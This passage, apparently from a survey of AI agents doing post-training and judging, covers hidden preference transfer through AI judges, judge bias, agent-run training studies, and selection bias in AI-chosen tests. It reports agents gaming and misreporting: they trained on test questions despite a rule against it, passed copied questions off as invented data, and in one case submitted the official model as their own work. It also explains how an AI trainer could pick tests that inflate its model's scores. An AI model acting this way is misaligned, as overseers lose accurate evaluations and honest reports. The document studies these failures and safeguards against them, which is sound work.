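The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one. Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the numbers accounted for much of the preference. When they generated new lists with the same frequencies but no other pattern, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

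The effect also depends on how the learner is trained and tested. When Nief and colleagues used the same opening prompt in training and testing, the learner mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. When they left the prompt out of the test, it mentioned them in only 12.9%. They found no effect when training changed all of the learner's parameters instead of a small added set, and concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of training only the added set. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when training changed all the parameters, so that technique can't be the whole explanation.

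For AI feedback, it matters more whether a judge can pass on a preference through its verdicts alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral learner write number lists and a judge choose the best and worst of each group. Training on these choices moved the learner towards the judge's favourite animal, though less clearly for pandas than for cats and lions. However, the judge picked the lists whose probability rose most when a prompt told it to love the animal, which isolates the preference in a way that ordinary judging does not.

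Kim and Choi removed that simplification by using the judge's full score as the reward. The learner wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the judge was a copy of the learner's own base model with an added preference for one animal. The preference transferred to the learner in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small, and in several of those settings the learner's answers did not measurably change. The score also measured how probable the text was under the judge, rather than its quality. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to choose a judge unrelated to the learner.

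### Judges that prefer familiar answers

An unrelated judge may also avoid a more ordinary bias. Several studies had found that AI judges favour their own answers, but a judge that fails a question may also be bad at marking it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes by subtracting the judge's support for another model's equally poor answer:

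```
self-preference = P(judge picks its own poor answer) − P(judge picks another model's poor answer)
```

On one set of everyday requests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters picked its own poor answers 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some judges still showed a clear bias. For Google's Gemma 2, 22.9 of the original 43.5 points remained.

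Judges can also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other three. For example, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with 54.4% from the others. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. These are older models, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern among newer ones. Every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did.

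The order of the answers had a larger effect than model family. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs, more than the 50% expected from random choice. Asking the judges twice, once in each order, and counting a reversal as a tie removes most of this bias but discards more than half of the verdicts.

The effect of a judge's bias towards its own model family depends on how the training recipe uses its verdicts. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, and all the answers in a group come from the same learner. If the judge gives each of them a 7-point bonus, the average also rises by 7 points and the training signal stays the same. A preference for predictable wording doesn't cancel out, because some of the learner's answers are more predictable than others. Training could therefore gradually push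 the learner towards the judge's style. The family bonus has its full effect when a trainer uses the judge to choose between answers from different models, or between finished learners.

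## Running a complete post-training project

An AI judge makes one kind of decision inside a recipe that people wrote. Turning a base model into a useful assistant also requires finding data, choosing the training methods and their order, repairing broken code, dividing up the computing time and picking a checkpoint to submit. In two studies from 2026, agents did nearly all of this work. In the first, the agents had ten hours on one graphics processor, and their results fell well short of the official versions of the same models. In the second, four agents had 32 processors and four days, and their result matched one official version.

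### Ten hours on one processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, an Nvidia H100 processor, internet access and a ten-hour limit, but no training code, data or settings. The agent could train the model by any method, provided that it did not train on the test questions, alter the evaluation program or start from a different model. Pairing four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks produced 28 projects. The benchmarks covered competition mathematics, school mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

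In one of these projects, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B, a base model from Google, to complete short Python functions. The agent found a public collection of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test problems, and began training on 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the run hit a time limit with 38% of its steps done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and tracked down a missing configuration file, after which the trained model solved 28.7% of 150 test problems. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. Before any training, Gemma had scored 0%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62.

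For the overall score, Rank and colleagues gave each benchmark a weight in inverse proportion to the gap between the official models and the untrained ones. Untrained models scored 7.5% overall and official ones 51.1%. With these weights, the score follows directly from the average share of the gap that an agent closes:

```
overall score = 7.5 + (51.1 − 7.5) × average share of the gap closed
```

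The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, so on average it closed 36% of the gap. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, which closed 47% of the gap on the same scale.

Much of this improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. On science questions with four options, the untrained models scored 8.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required form. When Rank and colleagues added a few worked examples to the base models' prompts, without any training, the overall score rose to 18.1%. The models Opus 4.6 trained were far better than these prompted models at function calling (75.9% against 1.7%), but worse at programming (24.7% against 31.5%) and school mathematics (41.0% against 45.0%). Function calling accounts for all of Opus 4.6's 5.1-point overall lead over prompting.

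The agents also left much of their freedom unused. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only agents built on Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and they always used GRPO after a first round of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of its projects and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Many agents also stopped early, although longer runs tended to score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours.

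Scores rose quickly with newer models. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and about half a year later Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now charts the benchmark's public leaderboard, which also records the software that each agent ran in. That software can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's agent program and 7.7% in an open-source alternative.

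### A narrow win at function calling

On a few projects, a model trained by an agent beat the official version. In the most striking case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling test, while Google's official version scored 67%. The test gives the model a request and a description of a function, and the model has to write the matching call with exactly the right values. Another agent-trained model beat the official SmolLM3 on the same test, 91% to 84%.

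Google trained its version to hold conversations, reason, write code and handle many languages. The agent could sacrifice all of that for one skill with a strict output format. It could also run the target benchmark as often as it liked during the project, so the 89% is partly a development score. Rank and colleagues caught the same agent training on this benchmark's own questions with three of the four base models. They give any such run the untrained model's score, so the 89% must come from a run that passed their check, but the agent's record still gives reason for doubt.

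The only win outside function calling was on science questions, where an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and Google's scored 31%. The test had 448 questions, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### How agents broke the rules

Rank and colleagues had another agent check the code from each run for forbidden data or models. It found 23 cases of contamination among five of the agents added later in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, or one run in seven, and eight of those 12 were on the programming benchmark.

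In the simplest cases, an agent loaded the test questions and trained on them. Others copied questions into their own scripts and presented them as practice material they had invented, in one case after renaming the functions. A less obvious method was to study which test questions the learner got wrong and write training examples aimed at those. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 instead submitted the official version of the model as its own work, and admitted this in a code comment.

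Some agents knew the rule they broke. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had access to a paid OpenAI model for marking answers, and about two and a half hours into one run it noted that it was not allowed to use that model to write training data. Around four and a half hours later, when its own attempts were still producing garbled text, it used the model to write training data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

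They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more, because the best agent had the most violations. This evidence is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both broke the rules and scored only about 10%. Opus 4.6 also ran every project three times, which gave it more opportunities to break the rules than the agents that ran each project once. The counts are approximate, since the checking agent can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen.

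### Giving agents a set procedure

Agents working without guidance often fail at routine steps. They may format the training data wrongly or lose track of which checkpoint they were testing. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides instructions and scripts for planning an attempt, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. Before building a dataset, the agent must look at how the test presents its questions. After an evaluation, it must read 15 randomly chosen answers and decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format.

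On the PostTrainBench tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with these tools and 23.2% without them. The same model in different agent software improved from 19.7% to 23.4%, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 12.1% to 19.6%. In Rank and colleagues' tests, an agent's overall score typically varied by about two points between repeated runs, so any one of these gains could be partly luck. Chance is less likely to explain why all three scores improved.

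Nearly nine-tenths of the first agent's gain came from function calling and science questions. The function calling score rose from 74% to 97%. The science score rose from 22%, slightly below what guessing would get, to 29%, so here too the agent may largely have taught its learners to answer in the right format. The competition mathematics score stayed below 4%.

Yu and colleagues then removed one tool at a time and repeated the projects that used the base model Qwen3-4B. The agent had scored 32.6% with all the tools and 26.7% with none. It scored 29.1% without the data tool, about 24% without the evaluation tool, about 24% without the planning and logging tools, and 20.2% without the training tool. So in three of the four cases, the agent did worse with most of the tools than with none. Perhaps the tools depend on one another. Scores based on a single base model may also vary by several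 points from run to run, in which case the ranking of the tools means little.

The tools helped the agent but also limited it to one training program and required that any supervised fine-tuning update all of the learner's parameters. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the experience of human engineers, written down for the agent to follow.

The agents continued training from an earlier checkpoint 322 times and went back to the base model only 133 times, probably because ten hours leave little time for fresh starts. They used augmentation only four times, although people use it routinely. They tried preference optimisation 35 times, but only one attempt coincided with an improvement. Choosing data that closely resembled the benchmark coincided with an improvement in 8 of 26 attempts.

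### Four agents and 104 hours

PostTrainBench requires a model specialized in one skill, while *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required one model with six skills and allowed far more computing. Four agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight graphics processors, worked as a team on Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their one-sentence goal was to raise the model's score on a development suite as high as possible.

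Other projects give agents a smaller part of the job. Zhou and colleagues mention Agent² RL-Bench, which tests whether agents can build the systems for reinforcement learning, and EvoTrainer, which develops a model and its training software together. RSIBench-Data gave its agents control of little except the data.

The development suite covered competition mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge, instruction following, and ALFWorld, a text game in which the model does household tasks step by step. A second suite tested the same six skills with different material, and the agents did not know it existed. They could use public datasets, problems they generated themselves, and answers from models they had trained. They could not call or download any other model, so they could not have a stronger model write their training examples.

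The project lasted 104 hours, during which the agents launched 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations. They spent 87% of the time waiting for results and only 3.6% reasoning about them. Zhou and colleagues put the total cost at about $11,800, with $1,074 going to the agents' model calls and the rest to renting processors. The best development score reached about 50 after $1,100 of spending and about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost roughly another $8,000.

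### From a repetition to a new training procedure

Ten hours in, Agent 3 had fine-tuned its first model, which scored 49.7 on the development suite. The agent then examined every answer that had hit the length limit. On the logic puzzles, 292 of 500 answers had hit it, and 238 of those had got stuck repeating the same text. In programming, 331 of the 351 answers that hit the limit had got stuck in the same way. Of the answers that did finish, 71% were right in logic and 90% in programming. Those were probably the easier questions, but the repetition was clearly lowering the model's score by a lot.

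The cause was a difference between the test and the training. On five of the six tasks, the evaluator used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. During reinforcement learning, the model instead sampled each token at random according to its probability. A random pick can break a repetition, so sampled answers rarely got stuck. Reinforcement learning can discourage a fault only if it appears in the training answers, and after 25 steps of ordinary GRPO, the greedy answers were getting stuck as often as before.

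Agent 3 stopped that run and wrote a new procedure, which generated each training answer greedily with a probability of one quarter. Suppose the model gives four answers to a problem. Two sampled answers are right, a third is wrong, and the fourth is greedy and gets stuck. GRPO then scores the stuck answer as follows:

```
rewards:                        1, 1, 0, 0       average 0.5, spread 0.5
advantage of the stuck answer:  (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1
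```

The negative value makes the repetitive answer less likely. After 20 steps of training with the new procedure, stuck answers on a small set of validation questions had fallen from 86 to 18. After 40 steps, the development score was 57.3. The other three agents all adopted the change within six hours of its first use, and Agent 1 reported that it had helped raise its own model's score from 52.2 to 56.5.

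The drop in stuck answers is good evidence that Agent 3 had found the cause, because the earlier run had made no difference to them. The new procedure's contribution to the 7.6-point rise in the score is less clear. The agent rebuilt the set of training problems at the same time and removed the larger logic puzzles, and more reinforcement learning might have raised the score in any case. The fault also mattered partly because the evaluator did not sample answers. If it had, far fewer would have got stuck.

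Still, this is a clearer case of learning from results than most of the agent experiments offer. An agent that wrote all its recipes in advance could not have known that this model would repeat itself. The diagnosis also required more than a score, so Agent 3 wrote a short program to sort the failures by type, using the full set of answers that Athanor's evaluator returned on the development suite.

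### Merging models and training them on their own answers

The agents' later gains came mainly from merging models. Merging two models means averaging their corresponding parameters, which works here because all the models were trained from the same base model. When Agent 4 merged two teammates' models that each scored about 57, the result scored 60.0. Merging needs no training, so it takes little compute beyond the evaluation.

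Agent 3 then moved a merged model further in the direction in which training had already taken it:

```
new model = base + f × ( merged model − base )
```

If a parameter is 0.10 in the base model and 0.20 in the merged one, f = 1.2 sets it to 0.22. Raising f from 1.0 to 1.2 increased the logic score from 56.4 to 63.0, but raising it to 1.3 lowered the general knowledge score by about two points. The best model made this way came from Agent 4 and scored 65.5.

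In the last stage, the agents had a merged model answer each training problem four times, kept the shortest correct answer, and fine-tuned the model on the kept answers. Agent 3's first round raised its model's score by one point, and later rounds changed it by at most 0.2. The team's final submission, an average of models from Agents 2 and 3, scored 66.1.

The agents exchanged no models for nearly 16 hours. Then the project's operator told them that only the team's best submission would count. This rule had applied from the start but was missing from their instructions. The first agent copied a teammate's model 56 seconds later. The message changed how the agents did their research, although it contained no research advice. Models that contained only one agent's training reached 61.7 at best, while merges across agents reached 65.5.

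### Level with one official model

The comparison is with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Alibaba's assistant built on a model of the same size. On the development suite, the agents' model scored 67.3 and Alibaba's scored 66.5. On the hidden suite, they scored 48.2 and 47.9. The table breaks down the hidden-suite scores and adds Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, Alibaba's version for step-by-step reasoning.

| Hidden test | Base model | Agents' model | Official instruct model | Official reasoning model |
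|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Programming | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

These figures come from a second measurement, which Zhou and colleagues added after the project because the official reasoning models had been running out of space for their answers. In the first measurement, which followed the protocol they had fixed beforehand, the agents' model scored slightly lower than the official one, with 66.1 against 66.4 on the development suite and 46.7 against 48.0 on the hidden one. The 95% interval for the difference on the hidden suite runs from −4.0 to +1.3 points in the first measurement and from −2.0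 to +2.6 in the second. Zhou and colleagues write that the agents' model "matches or surpasses" the official one, but these results give good support only for "matches".

The tie also depends on which skills the suite includes, because the two models have different strengths that happen to average out over the six scores. Without the household game, the agents' model trails by 3.7 points on the development suite and 4.2 on the hidden one under the original protocol, and by 1.8 and 1.2 in the second measurement. The agents had trained their model on expert play from this game, and the hidden test used two other types of task from the same game. Leaving out the logic puzzles instead would put the agents' model 3.4 points ahead on the hidden suite.

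A more serious problem with the comparison is that the agents' model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the official instruct model has no separate reasoning stage and gives shorter answers. The official reasoning model is a closer match, and it leads the agents' model by about 13 points on the development suite and 15 on the hidden one. An older official model that also reasons first leads by only 2.4 points on the hidden suite. So the agents produced a model that reasons at length and does about as well, on average, as the official instruct model.

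The result is unlikely to come from picking the luckiest score. From the second day, the agents noticed that their best single evaluations tended to be too high, and they retested 23 leading models. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, usually by less than a point. The four agents' final submissions also scored within two points of one another on the hidden suite, though this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the agents had been copying and merging each other's models for days.

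### What people supplied

People chose the goal, the base model and both test suites, and built the evaluator. They also provided 447 public datasets, from which a program had removed 40,113 rows that overlapped with test questions in either suite. Zhou and colleagues later searched for hidden questions in the datasets behind the submission and found none in the 61 they could scan fully. Another 47 were lost or too large to scan fully. The operator decided to stop after the best score rose by less than a point in a day.

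The agents also started with working code for fine-tuning, GRPO, merging and several other methods. Run unchanged, this code produced a model that closed 30% of the gap between the base model and the official instruct model on the hidden suite. The agents' submission closed 97% under the same protocol. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the agents did with the code, though neither the 67-point difference nor the full 97% accurately measures their contribution. Nobody ran the same team without starter code. Zhou and colleagues had also studied agents' behaviour in earlier versions of Athanor and removed whatever slowed them down.

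The contrast with PostTrainBench does not measure how much agents improved during 2026, because a newer model was not the only advantage Athanor's agents had. They also had working code and cleaned data, and their jobs used 3,086 processor-hours, while a PostTrainBench agent had ten.

The agents also had indirect help from a stronger model. All four chose the same public collection of worked solutions as their main source, which its publishers had produced with a stronger model. It supplied between 76% and 87% of the public examples in each agent's first training mixture. The ban on outside models prevented the agents from querying a stronger model but not from training on answers that one had already generated. Alibaba says it likewise trained its small Qwen3 models on the outputs of its larger ones, so neither side built its model from the base alone.

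### An early choice that nobody tested

The agents settled on that collection within the first hour, and none of them compared it with another source under the same conditions. They looked at 43 of the 447 datasets and used 27. At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that all the team's models derived from the same data, so it trained a new line from the base model on different data. The new models stayed at about 55 while the team's best was near 62, and merging one into the main line made the main line worse at logic, so the agent abandoned them. The decision was reasonable given the scores, but the new line had received much less work than the main line.

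The agents caught problems with the form of their data but seldom checked whether its answers were correct. They rejected worked solutions that were too long for the test's limit, removed 1,093 instructions that their reward program could not score, and repaired a step that had marked every puzzle as a duplicate. One agent noticed that some answers looked like noise and planned a filter but never ran it.

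The agents' work on logic puzzles shows both their care and their limits. They knew that their models hit the length limit on large puzzles, and they hoped that training on short correct answers would help. After four rounds, about 18% of logic answers still hit the limit. At hour 95, Agent 1 considered a more direct attempt and first counted the short correct solutions it could train on. Of 157 puzzles of one large size that the models had solved, only three had a correct solution of under 8,000 tokens, so the agent dropped the idea without spending any training time on it.

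The methods in the final recipe (fine-tuning, GRPO, merging, extrapolation and training on a model's own best answers) were all known before the project. The agents combined them, ordered them and fixed what went wrong, which is also much of what human teams do in post-training. But the search narrowed over time. The best score reached 60 within the first day and rose by about seven points in the next three. In the last two days, no step that led to the final model added new training data. Zhou and colleagues suspect that four copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and that a team of different models might search more widely, but they ran only one campaign and did not test this.

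## Choosing the test set

The agents in PostTrainBench and Athanor decided nearly everything about a model's post-training, but people chose the tests. Letting an AI trainer choose the tests is riskier than letting it make the other decisions. If it picks bad data or a bad architecture, the model scores low on a fair test and somebody notices. But a bad test may produce a high score, and nothing else in the project exposes the mistake.

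The risk depends on how much of the test the trainer chooses. Suppose the phone company from the earlier example lets its agent choose the development split. If the agent carelessly puts messages from the same customer in both the training and development sets, the development scores will be too high and the agent may choose a worse recipe. But the company will find out when it scores the finished model on its own hidden questions.

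Choosing the final test gives an agent greater power. It could leave out questions about refunds, which its model handles badly, and the company would learn of the problem from its customers. The agent has still more power if it also chooses what the test should measure. It might count any polite answer as good, even one that gets the amount on the bill wrong. Adding more questions or keeping them secret would not help, because every question would measure the wrong thing.

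### How selection inflates a score

Even an honest choice distorts a score. Suppose a trainer has produced 100 equally good models, each of which would get half of all possible questions right. It scores them on 500 questions and reports the best result:

```
standard error of one score     = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 500 )   = 2.24 points
expected highest of 100 scores  = 50 + 2.51 × 2.24       = 55.6%
```

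*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* uses the same multiplier, 2.51, to calculate the false gain from 99 new recipes. With this multiplier, the winner looks 5.6 points better than it is. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of models, reaching 8.6 points for 10,000 models, and halves if the test has four times as many questions.

This calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. Models scored on the same questions share much of their luck, which shrinks the false gain. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, the inflation becomes:

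```
expected inflation = 2.51 × 2.24 × √( 1 − ρ )
```

For models that are right half the time, ρ is twice the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, minus 1. If that share is 87.5%, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation falls to 2.8 points. If the share is 95%, the inflation is 1.8 points. Scoring the leading models again, as Athanor's agents did, averages out randomness in their answers but not the luck of which questions the test contains.

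The same arithmetic applies to choosing a test set. An agent with one finished model and 100 equally suitable sets of 500 questions can gain 5.6 points by picking the set on which the model scores highest, without changing the model.

A trainer that uses the scores to build its next model can inflate them much further. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the 100 models guess at random. Using only the scores, the trainer reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, then lets all 100 vote. The models now average about 1.8 points above chance on these questions, and the vote adds their advantages together. The combined model scores about 64% on the test but only 50% on new questions.

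### A held-out set for repeated use

Statisticians can correct for testing 100 models that somebody listed in advance. The correction fails when the design of each model depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed putting a program between the analyst and the held-out set. Their main method, Thresholdout, works as follows when the analyst is a trainer:

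1. The trainer submits a model.
2. The program calculates the model's score on the training set, which the trainer can use freely, and on the held-out set, which only the program can read.
3. The program compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold that includes some random noise.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training score. The trainer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
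5. If the difference is above the threshold, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With a threshold of about 3 points, the reply for a model that scores 81% in training and 80% on the held-out set is 81%. For a model that scores 90% and 79%, the reply might be 79.4%, and the trainer uses up one unit of its budget.

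The noise limits how much any single held-out question can influence a reply, so the trainer can't exploit the questions through a trick like the vote. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of models the program can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number above the threshold grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a method that only answers yes or no.

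Large neural networks can memorise their training examples, so they would exceed the threshold almost every time. For these networks, it makes more sense to compare the held-out score with a development score.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't require noise. Replies containing k bits of information can lead the trainer to at most 2ᵏ different models. If each has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the chance that the trainer's actual model gets one is at most 2ᵏ × β. For example, ten yes-or-no replies allow 1,024 models, so if the chance for each is one in a million, the chance for the trainer's model is at most about one in a thousand.

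### Why years of reuse did little harm

Researchers reused some famous tests for years without any such protection, with surprisingly little damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes two studies from 2019. In one, researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for a collection of small colour photographs. Models scored noticeably lower on the new pictures, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. The other study covered more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model. Contestants could see their scores on a public leaderboard throughout, but separate data decided the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public scores.

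One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, which reduces the inflation through the factor √(1 − ρ). Another is that cheating by trial and error is harder with 1,000 possible answers per question than with two. Reuse can still do harm. A 2025 reanalysis of hyperparameter searches found that overfitting to development scores was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

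This record may not apply to agents. Kaggle hid its test labels, and academic convention forbids training on test pictures. An agent may be able to open the test files, and it can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to make a few.

Bertran and colleagues tested agents built on Claude Opus on eight datasets, including photographs, census records and text. Each agent edited a training program and received a development score for every model but could not see the development questions. Development and held-out scores stayed close on all eight datasets over up to several hundred attempts.

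The agents hardly needed the exact scores. In a second version of the experiment, they learned only whether each model beat the previous best, and they did at least as well on the held-out data. Such limited feedback also makes it possible to bound the error in a score:

```
largest likely error = √( ln( 2N / δ ) / 2n )
```

N is the number of different sequences of replies the agent could have received, n is the number of questions, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 50 submissions, about 14 million sequences could lead to a seventh improvement. The largest likely error is then 4.7 points for 5,000 questions and about 15 points for 500, which is too large to be of much use. A tighter formula for right-or-wrong scoring gave limits between about 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the researchers observed gaps of at most 1.9 points there.

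Bertran and colleagues think overfitting was rare because good recipes are short. To test this, they had a language model compress each winning recipe into a 32-token description, which has little room for information about individual questions. They then gave a new agent the description and the training data, but no development scores. Its result came within 5% of the original, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

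When the agents could read the development questions and were told to maximise the score "at all costs", some trained on the questions. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the development score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. New agents working from 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the development score for each of these 38 checkpoints, and for only 6 of the other 64, so testing whether new agents can reproduce a score is a good way to detect such cheating.

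The good record of test reuse therefore seems to extend to agents that see only scores. The effect of reading the questions alone is less clear, because Bertran and colleagues also changed the instructions and, in several tasks, used smaller development sets or added wrong labels. But some agents misuse a test they can read even without encouragement, as when agents in PostTrainBench trained on test questions despite an explicit rule against it.

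An agent may also be able to read the scoring code but not the questions. If the code accepts any answer containing the right number, for example, the agent could train its model to list many numbers. A held-out set would not expose this if the same code scored it.

### Agents that make their own splits

MLE-bench turns past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on 22 of these competitions, and the best won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. The agents had only the labelled training data, so they had to measure their own progress. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the data into five parts, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

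Over 24 hours, one agent appeared to win more and more medals when judged by its own scores, but its true medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure the effect of misleading scores, Toledo and colleagues let the agents search using the real test scores instead. The medal rate rose by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the search method. Using the test scores only to pick the final model raised it by 9 to 13 points, so the agents had often built a better model than the one they submitted.

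These figures overstate the possible gain from better development scores, because picking the best of many models by test score also selects for luck on that test. Part of the measured gain is therefore the same inflation seen among the 100 equal models.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the problem to overfitting, but a follow-up from the same group, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), points to another cause. *AIRA2* divided the labelled data once, before the search began. The agents could train on 80% of it. A separate program scored every model on another 10%, without showing the agents the labels, and used the last 10% only to pick the final model. The table shows the average percentage of the human leaderboard that the agents beat across 30 competitions.

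| Who splits and scores | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent, for its own models | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, with one fixed split | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed split, the agents kept improving for three days, even though they had less data to train on. Choosing the final model by its score on the 10% of the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the first set, choosing by the untouched set should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame noise rather than overfitting. When every program makes its own split, a mediocre model with an easy split can outscore a better model with a hard one. Bugs do even more damage. In one run, faulty scoring code gave a perfect score whatever the data, which ruined the rest of the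 search.

The comparison doesn't show whether the agents were bad at choosing splits, because the new procedure also hid the labels and moved the scoring to a separate program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that an agent could make a consistent split itself. If so, stopping the agent from changing the split during the search might be enough.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents more of the work in *MLExpert*. Their agents converted old Kaggle competitions into new tasks by setting aside test data, hiding its labels and writing the scoring program. Another agent checked that the scoring program ran and that no example appeared in both the training and test data. People then reviewed 160 finished tasks and rejected six, about one in 27, because of faulty labels or scoring. That error rate is good enough for practice material, which is how Du and colleagues used the tasks, because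 a few bad tasks matter little among many good ones. It would be worrying if a single task were the only check on a finished product.

### Tests that look for failures

An AI can also choose a test that a model will do badly on, which is often more useful to a developer. A randomly chosen test may not reveal a weakness. Suppose most of the cats in a photograph collection are on sofas and most of the dogs are on grass. A classifier could learn to recognise sofas and grass and still do well on a random tenth of the photographs.

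*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) trains a network, the splitter, to find a division of the data that exposes such shortcuts. The splitter assigns every example to a training part or a test part. A second network, the predictor, trains from scratch on the training part and then answers the test part. The splitter learns from the result:

```
splitter's loss = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂
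```

L_gap is the cross-entropy between the splitter's decisions and the predictor's successes. It trains the splitter to move the kinds of example the predictor got right into the training part and leave the kinds it got wrong in the test part. Ω₁ keeps the test part close to a chosen size, and Ω₂ keeps the labels in similar proportions on both sides. Without these two terms, the splitter could make the task impossible by putting every cat in one part and every dog in the other. A new predictor then trains on the new division, and the process repeats. For the pet photographs, the splitter should end up with cats on grass and dogs on sofas in the test part.

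The researchers first rewarded the splitter with a single number based on the size of the drop in accuracy, but this gave it too little information about which examples to move. With the loss above, the method found a division of MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, on which a standard language model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 27.8%. MNLI has three possible answers, so the model did worse than guessing. This suggests it had learned a pattern that held in the training part but led to wrong answers in the test part. A wrong label can also make a correct prediction look like a failure, so somebody has to read the examples the splitter collects.

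*AutoBencher* (2024) has a language model write new questions instead of rearranging old ones. People first state what they want from a benchmark, such as being hard, separating good models from weak ones, and ranking models differently from existing tests. The language model proposes topics and writes questions about them, using reference material to help it get the answers right. The system then scores existing models on the questions, and the language model uses the results to propose better topics. Finally, the system ranks all the candidate datasets by the stated goals.

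The resulting datasets were 22% more difficult than benchmarks written by people, and their model rankings had a 27% lower correlation with existing rankings. They widened the accuracy gaps between models by only 1% on average. A version without the feedback produced easier and less novel datasets, though these still scored higher than the human-written ones on every measure, probably because the final ranking kept the best candidates.

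Wrong answers in the answer key could also produce some of these gains, because they make a test harder and change how it ranks models. The search could not establish whether the questions were correct and worth asking, so the researchers had people check.

A test built around one model's failures also makes comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose a model's expected score is 50% on each of 100 question sets, and the AI keeps the set with the lowest actual score. On average, the model scores 44.4% on that set. A new model that is no better but makes independent errors would be expected to score 50%, so it would appear 5.6 points better. A fair comparison requires new questions on the same topics.

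### When to trust a test that an AI chose

Before any model takes the test, the trainer should commit to the questions, the answers, the scoring program, the number of attempts and the rule for picking the winner. It could give the company a copy of the files, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anybody changed them. This prevents the trainer from trying 100 tests and reporting the one with the best result. Bertran and colleagues' guarantee similarly fails if somebody chooses the limits on submissions and improvements after seeing the replies.

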